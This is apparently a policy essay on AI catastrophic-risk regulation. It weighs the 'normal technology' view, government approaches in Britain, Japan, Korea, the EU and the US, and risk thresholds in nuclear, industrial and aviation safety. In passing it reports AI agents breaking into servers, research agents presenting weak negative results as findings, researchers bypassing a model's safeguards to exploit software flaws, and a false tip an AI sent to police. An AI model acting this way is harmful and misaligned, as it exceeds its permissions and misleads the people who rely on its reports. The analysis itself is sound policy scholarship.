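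The cyber centre described what criminals did with the tools they had in autumn 2026, while the institute measured the best models available. Attackers will probably catch up, since OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Advice that stops nearly all of today's attacks may therefore stop fewer in a year, even if every hospital follows it.

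Kapoor and Narayanan now consider it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they call for urgent action despite their uncertainty. They say they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and therefore how quickly it could improve in a field such as cybersecurity. They consider cyberattacks unusual because an agent can carry them out from start to finish, so they would deal with biological and military risks separately.

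### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information alone does not make someone capable of bioterrorism. They had argued that AI creates this danger no more than the internet does, since the internet already contains a lot of relevant information. A trial of a real task is better evidence than a written exam because it tests the practical skills that a model can't supply.

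However, a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and 10 percent of the unaided group succeeded. If AI raised the success rate to 15 percent, the difference would usually not be statistically significant in a trial of this size. An increase that small might still matter if many people were trying.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or newer models. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). That was a company's judgment about which precautions to take, and a new laboratory trial would be stronger evidence.

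### Forecasting against machines

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They reasoned that such events involve a lot of chance and good human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy. The prediction matters for resilience because they expect AI to be easier to control if it isn't much more capable than people using AI.

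The gap between AI and professional forecasters has narrowed quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points a year earlier. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

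Strictly, the prediction still holds, because the programs have matched people but not meaningfully outperformed them. The prediction even implies that programs should get better until they approach the limit set by chance and then stop improving. The gap was already about as small in spring 2026, so the programs did not gain a clear lead over the summer. But we would also see two nearly equal results if AI were on its way past human ability. The next few comparisons should help distinguish these possibilities, since a growing lead for the programs would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people are already near the limit.

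The Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck strongly influences who wins any one contest and because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. Forecasting contests also don't test their companion prediction that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

It is less clear what people still contribute when they have AI's help. In chess, as the 2025 essay acknowledges, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move. If professional forecasters eventually do best by copying a program's answer, they will be as accurate as AI only because they have stopped using their own judgment, which would be a poor basis for human control.

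### Adoption where mistakes are costly

The 2025 essay supported its claim of slow adoption partly with a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as tools that judge the risk of crime or child mistreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because organisations find it hard to test complex models for every situation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential work, even where no regulation prevented it.

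For work in general, they cited an August 2024 study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Counting users can therefore exaggerate AI's effects. However, the figures are too old to describe the end of 2026, and they don't separate uses like medical diagnosis from uses like office email.

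Recent evidence differs by sector. In transport and law, resistance still slows AI down. Kapoor and colleagues cite opposition to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In critical infrastructure, the danger is adopting AI too quickly, as Pendleton and colleagues warned. Resistance and haste can coexist, because a power company may add AI to its office software long before it lets AI control a power station. To judge the assumption, regulators would need to know how many important decisions AI makes in each sector and how easily a person can reverse them.

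AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have not needed decades to reorganize their work around AI, and the July break-in suggests that this work is a high-stakes use of the technology. The 2025 essay treated the speed of AI development as largely separate from the speed of its effects on society, so it gave less attention to adoption by AI companies.

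### Can AI agents do AI research?

Narayanan and Kapoor expected the role of automation in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when AI takes over. They and their colleagues have since run tests of research agents, which STABL plans to repeat.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and access to computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

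The agents did all the programming without help and proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded to these reviews by adding caveats. A second model, given one of the same questions, failed in similar ways.

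Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a public position to defend, although the team released the reviews so that others could check them. A separate test gave a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently developed. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement.

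Agents can speed up AI research without completing a project alone, so neither test shows that the research is proceeding at its old pace. Udinmwen reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though they fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks in one area. METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

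Research could speed up suddenly even if automation is gradual. Suppose agents do a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If f is 50 percent, the speed doubles, and the remaining human work prevents it from rising further, which is the kind of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Raising f from 50 to 60 percent increases the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, but raising it from 80 to 90 percent increases it from 5 to 10 times. In practice, agents take time, and long experiments are part of the work that stays slow. Even so, a steady rise in automation could leave hospitals and power companies much less time to prepare than its early years would suggest.

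## Which governments have taken this approach, and for what reasons?

Most of the governments that rely on existing regulators chose to do so between 2023 and 2025, before AI agents had broken into any servers. Their official reasons are mainly economic growth, competition with other countries and the powers regulators already have. Some officials mentioned catastrophe but gave no numerical estimate of the risk.

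### Britain

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which is probably the clearest official plan for sector-based regulation. Ministers set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision, and asked existing regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority to apply them in their own fields. They did not create a new AI regulator or a legal duty to follow the principles.

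Ministers gave two main reasons. The first was that rigid new legal requirements "could hold back AI innovation" and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. The second was that the danger depended on how AI was used, so a chatbot that sorts customer requests for a clothing shop would need less supervision than a similar program that helps to diagnose patients.

In the white paper, ministers also classed existential risk from AGI as high-impact but low-probability, and wanted a central team to monitor such risks. That October, the Government Office for Science wrote that it could not rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts considered one very unlikely. Britain judged catastrophe improbable but still set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's models on the hardened network. The government gave the institute no legal power to demand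 access to models, so it began work with whatever access companies agreed to provide.

British ministers did not intend the 2023 plan to be permanent. In February 2024 they wrote that every country would eventually need legislation, once people understood the risks better. The Labour Party won power that July after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill and was instead consulting on an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could test products with some rules temporarily relaxed.

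### Japan and South Korea

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. The law imposes no fines and requires no licences. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate when AI violates people's rights and then offer guidance. The Cabinet Office explained that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were anxious about it. The office expected criminal law and existing industry laws to keep dealing with most harms.

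The stated aims of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also include making the country more competitive, along with protecting people's rights and dignity. But the Korean law is stricter. Companies that provide AI for sensitive uses such as healthcare and hiring must manage its risks, and so must developers of models trained with exceptional amounts of computing power. The penalties are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines.

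### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines both kinds of rule. Most of it regulates AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. National authorities do most of the supervision, and many already oversee the products or services concerned.

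A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

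The Commission's 2021 proposal contained only the rules based on how AI is used. The European Parliament and member states added the duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as it was becoming clear that one model could serve every sector at once. General-purpose agents create the same problem for sector regulators.

The first reason EU legislators gave was to protect the single market, because separate national laws would have made it harder to sell AI across borders. They also had a legal motive, since the EU's treaties give it broad power to harmonise rules for its internal market but no general power over AI. Legislators also wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In the preamble they listed dangers from general-purpose models, including help with biological weapons and the loss of human control, but did not say how likely these were.

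To reduce costs for businesses, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which are the part of the act that most resembles ordinary regulation. It left the August 2026 date for general-purpose models in place.

### The United States and the dispute over state laws

The sector approach once had support from both American parties. In December 2024, a 24-member House of Representatives task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu recommended that agencies use their existing powers over AI in their own fields. The task force reasoned that these agencies knew their fields best. It also wanted Congress to ask first whether AI had created a new problem or only a new case of one the law already covered, and to proceed in small steps because the technology was changing fast.

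The Trump administration also prefers existing agencies, but its main argument is the race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," President Trump said in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The administration has spent much of its effort trying to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ban on enforcing them. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were looking for another way to pass a ban that November. The president then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC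 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress. No court has settled the question. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI over Colorado's 2024 AI law could have tested it. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and endangered American leadership in AI. But in May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notifying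 people. EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

States have passed most of the binding American rules aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point to laws in California and New York that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. An Illinois law will soon require independent audits as well. Technology companies want a single national rulebook instead, which would be cheaper to follow than fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes their case in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

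Someone can support sector regulators without wanting to remove these laws. If the federal government removed them without replacing them, hospitals and banks would still have their regulators, but nobody would have to tell the public how a new model might cause a disaster. That would weaken premise 3 of the case for ordinary regulation, that such regulation can handle the remaining risk.

### Does any government rely on a low estimate?

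Trump comes closest to this approach, having called the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, but his administration is less united than that suggests. In spring 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Wall Street Journal that the "ultimate threat" from AI was that someone could use biological data to produce something ten times worse than Covid. *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, also quotes Bessent as saying that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". An official who believes both may oppose a slowdown because they fear losing to China, without thinking that AI is safe.

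Elsewhere, the official reasons do not depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Japan's government wanted more people to use AI, and the EU wanted a single market. These aims do not show whether Japanese or European officials think the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

These governments have also acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

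Japan's government never argued that the risk was below 1 percent, so critics who think a 1 percent risk is too high can't refute its policy just by defending that estimate. They can object that the government has not explained what level of risk it accepts. Supporters of ordinary regulation can cite Japan or Britain as examples of the policy, but the number of countries that follow it is not evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

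### The White House and Claude Mythos

The US government began to control the release of AI models in spring 2026, before Congress had passed a law for this purpose. The White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos, its model with strong hacking skills. According to Transformer, officials seemed worried that criminals or hostile states might get hold of those skills. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve new customers and the government at once, a concern that has little to do with safety.

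The White House had no specific authority to block the model and had set no threshold for when it would step in. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with a government it was already quarrelling with. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit software flaws. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The White House also reportedly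 pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after private negotiations.

The remaining measure is the 30-day review that Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up. Companies may decline to take part, but the procedure is at least published.

These interventions were small compared with a ban, and they did not last. But Narayanan and Kapoor define an extraordinary measure partly by whether officials bypassed normal lawmaking, and officials bypassed it completely with the request about Mythos. Export controls are based in law, but Congress designed them to keep sensitive goods from other countries, and here they cut off American users too. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a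 statute.

The episode somewhat weakens the case that existing powers are enough. Within a few months, an administration that opposed new AI rules wanted to delay particular models, and its powers were poorly suited to this. Nothing terrible happened when the restrictions ended, as supporters of ordinary regulation could point out. But a few months without a disaster are weak evidence about a danger that even worried forecasters expect to be rare.

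### Three bills in Congress

*Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) reports that lawmakers introduced dozens of AI bills in 2026. Three of them would go well beyond sector rules.

| Bill | Main measures | Who would enforce it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety plans, incident reports and, for the largest developers, outside audits | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | Introduced in July; sponsors are revising it |
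| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful systems and must obey emergency orders to do so | The Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July; not passed |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September; not passed |

Obernolte and Lieu, the former leaders of the 2024 task force, are among the sponsors of the first two bills. On 23 July 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Both men still support sector regulation, but they now also want federal duties on the developers of the most powerful models. In the spring they proposed a separate bill to put more than 20 of the task force's recommendations into law.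 The FRONTIER Act would also leave in force generally applicable laws and state rules for businesses and people who use AI.

The Hugging Face break-in explains only part of this change. It became public a week before the AI Kill Switch Act appeared, and Lieu warned that powerful systems can "go rogue". But the FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June, more than a month before the break-in. Obernolte said the act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

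The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Finance and aviation already use audits and incident reports, and Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers. The main dispute is over state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden some of them for three years. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. That would protect the Illinois audits but give companies less of the uniformity they want.

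The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the bill's definition of this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A broad reading of "risky" could cover the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, while a narrow one might not apply until a system was already hard to stop. The bill leaves the details to the government's cybersecurity agency. A company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

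A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Developers of other advanced AI would have to submit their plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violations could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison. Casar defended the bill by saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

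Even people who campaign for AI safety disagree about that bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban. He welcomed the AI Kill Switch Act because no current law guarantees that a company can shut down its own model.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the prospects of a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in place, though Trump could still veto it.

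### Old laws or a new agency?

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the government should stop stretching old laws to cover AI. They borrow the idea of "technical debt" from software, where shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline make each new feature harder to build. The United States, they say, has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other purposes and industries to new technology. The June export controls are a recent example.

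Ramzanali and Lenhart think a law covering only a few AI developers would also be incomplete. Developers train models on data from websites and data brokers, run them on rented cloud computers and reach customers through search engines and app stores. The same large companies dominate many of these markets, which Congress has hardly regulated. Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore want a new expert agency with power over safety testing, transparency, competition and the protection of personal data.

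Some technology leaders prefer an industry body. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers run and fund. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart respond that FINRA works only because a federal agency supervises it and nearly a century of securities law supports it, neither of which exists for AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, doubts that FINRA polices brokers well even with that support.

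Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The stronger argument against a new agency is that, historically, new agencies have been slow to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, after a financial crisis had made the need obvious. The bureau opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect only in 2014. With a similar delay in AI regulation, companies would release several generations of models before the rules took effect.

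Industries can also capture the agencies that regulate them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and from 1938 to 1978 it admitted no new major airline. An AI agency that behaved the same way would produce the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear from licensing.

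The risk that companies would capture a new agency is real, but it isn't a reason to keep the present arrangement. Companies can capture an old agency too, and they have at least as much influence over a president who settles restrictions with them in private. A new agency would have to publish its rules and defend them in court. A better objection is that a new agency would take time to set up. Congress could reduce the delay by giving the first duties to an existing department, as the FRONTIER Act would, and moving them to a specialised agency later. It built the consumer finance bureau in much this way, largely by transferring powers from seven existing agencies, which kept enforcing the old rules until the bureau opened.

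## How much risk do nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries accept?

Any agency that licensed AI would have to decide how much risk is too much. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have already published such limits, and critics of ordinary regulation often compare AI with them. Some limits apply to individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies from a hazard. Others apply to societal risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills at least a given number of people in one event. Still others cover the failure of a machine, whether or not anybody dies.

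| Hazard | Limit | Unit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death near an American nuclear plant | 5 in 10 million | Per neighbour, per plant-year | Policy goal |
| Cancer death near an American nuclear plant | 2 in a million | Per neighbour, per plant-year | Policy goal |
| Damage to an American reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | Benchmark |
| Death of a member of the British public from an industrial hazard | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Per person, per year | Guideline |
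| Accident that kills 50 or more people at a British industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | Per site, per year | Guideline |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an American airliner | 1 in a billion | Per condition, per flight-hour | Guidance on a binding rule |

### The American nuclear goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor approved reactors for decades without stating how safe a reactor had to be. They chose specific hypothetical severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required each plant to be able to handle them. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk existed until the agency published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975.

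That study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). In March 1979, after American power reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years in total, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt by then was about 2.5 percent. The accident might have been bad luck, but a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain what level of safety it was aiming for.

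Experts proposed very different limits. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power industry, suggested at most 1 death per 10,000 people a year, because people accept about that much risk in ordinary life. Engineers at the reactor company General Atomic offered two possible limits on later cancer deaths from an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The limit would be either 100 deaths or 0.1, depending on how much weight society wanted to give nuclear risk.

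The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, after a two-year trial, and has not changed them since. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' existing risks of dying in an accident or from cancer. The accident goal covers prompt deaths and applies to the average person within a mile of the site, while the cancer goal applies to people within ten miles. The absolute figures in the table correspond to annual background risks of about 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancers. The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because they expected that people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry, but they added that a plant could exceed it without posing a significant extra risk.

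The NRC's advisory committee pointed out that the cancer goal limits individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people live nearby. A plant beside a city has to meet the same figure as one beside a village, even though the goal refers to "the population", which makes it sound like a limit on total deaths.

Deaths are hard to calculate because they depend on the wind, the evacuation and much else, so in practice NRC staff look mostly at the chance of damage to the reactor's core. *SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990), the memorandum that passed the commission's decisions to its staff, called a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". But the commission also told its staff not to turn such figures into licensing requirements, because the calculations were too uncertain. Operators instead get a licence by complying with detailed regulations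 on design, construction and operation.

The benchmark still affects what operators have to do. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation" but influenced regulatory decisions, mainly about whether to order improvements at existing plants. For example, if an improvement would lower a plant's core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 a year, the staff count it as clearly substantial and then compare its cost with its benefits.

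Core damage also does not necessarily cause mass death, because most reactors have a containment building to hold in the radiation. For one new class of reactor, the NRC approved a goal that containment should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. Combined with the core damage limit, this would allow a serious release about once in 100,000 reactor-years. The 1986 policy had suggested a stricter guideline of one large release in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the goals for deaths.

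### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's limits also began with nuclear power. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is, but tolerate it if they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible.

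HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies this idea to all industries. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable for members of the public who have it imposed on them, whatever the benefits. For workers the limit is 1 in 1,000. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. The limit for the public is close to the risk of dying in a traffic accident in Britain when HSE first wrote about tolerability, and 1 in a million is close to the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home.

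HSE describes these numbers as guidelines for use with common sense and says the upper limits "rarely bite". It derived those limits from the activities hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, 1 in 21,438 British construction workers died at work, about a twentieth of the limit. The public's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was 1 in 1.5 million.

HSE kept taking action over gas even though the average risk was that small, because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and so put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk than the average suggested. Similarly, after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run certain adventure activities for children, although such activities had killed few people. Licensing is normally for hazards such as explosives factories and nuclear plants,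 but the public expected an especially high standard of care.

Between the two levels, companies have a legal duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), though the numbers themselves are not law. Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, British courts have held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A new valve would halve that chance for 20 years. Over that time it would prevent an average of 0.02 deaths (20 people × 0.00005 per year × 20 years). If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. The company would have to buy the valve at £40,000, and probably at £100,000 too, since a cost two and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly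 disproportionate. It could refuse to buy the valve at £5 million. HSE has set no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

Inspectors seldom need such a calculation, because HSE expects every company to follow recognised good practice first, whatever its risk estimates are. If good practice is to fit a guard on a machine, the company must fit one even when the machine runs for only a few minutes. Occasionally HSE concludes that no precaution would work reliably. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, in 1967 because it vaporises easily and employers could hardly keep workers from breathing it.

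### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk does not capture how deaths are grouped. Suppose each of a million people has a one in a million chance of dying from a hazard each year. The hazard might kill about one person every year, or it might kill nobody for a very long time and then kill all million at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but most people would consider the second far worse.

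Engineers show the difference on a graph called an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The curve slopes downwards because an accident that kills at least 100 people also counts as one that kills at least 10. A regulator can draw a limit line on the graph and check whether any part of a site's curve lies above it.

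HSE has fixed one point on such a line. It considers a site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived near refineries and chemical stores. HSE studied the danger, companies made improvements, Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit other accidents, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

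Engineers usually extend the British point to other death tolls by drawing a line on which an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Dutch authorities long used a steeper line for sites that handle dangerous substances, on which such an accident had to be a hundred times as rare.

| Deaths in one accident | British point, extended | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
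| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The gap grows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000. In practice the two countries differed less, because British companies have to keep reducing risks below the line, while Dutch local authorities could exceed the guide value if they justified it. Britain is also stricter about nuclear sites, where its regulator aims to keep the chance of an accident that would kill 100 or more people below 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of what the extended line would allow.

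A steeper line gives more weight to a thousand deaths in one accident than to a thousand deaths in separate accidents. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild version of this weighting in 1980. It would have raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that one accident with 1,000 deaths counted as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC left this out of its final goals. Opponents of such weighting can argue that it leads governments to spend more on preventing some deaths than others. Supporters can reply that a huge accident also destroys communities and overwhelms hospitals, which a count of deaths leaves out.

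British inspectors have had limited means of enforcing the societal limit. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, the policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Companies were expected to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes the agency's view that judgments about gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A company could therefore have to spend more on a precaution if an accident might kill many people at once, but only where individuals also faced enough risk for HSE to act.

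### One in a billion per flight-hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure condition is a failure of an aircraft's systems that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less, which is the best-known risk figure in aviation. This interpretation has no legal force, and manufacturers may propose another way to meet the rule.

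The figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were working out safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

1. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight-hours.
2. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to faults in aircraft systems, which gave one in 10 million flight-hours.
3. They decided that a new aircraft should do better than that.
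4. Adding up every possible fault proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion.

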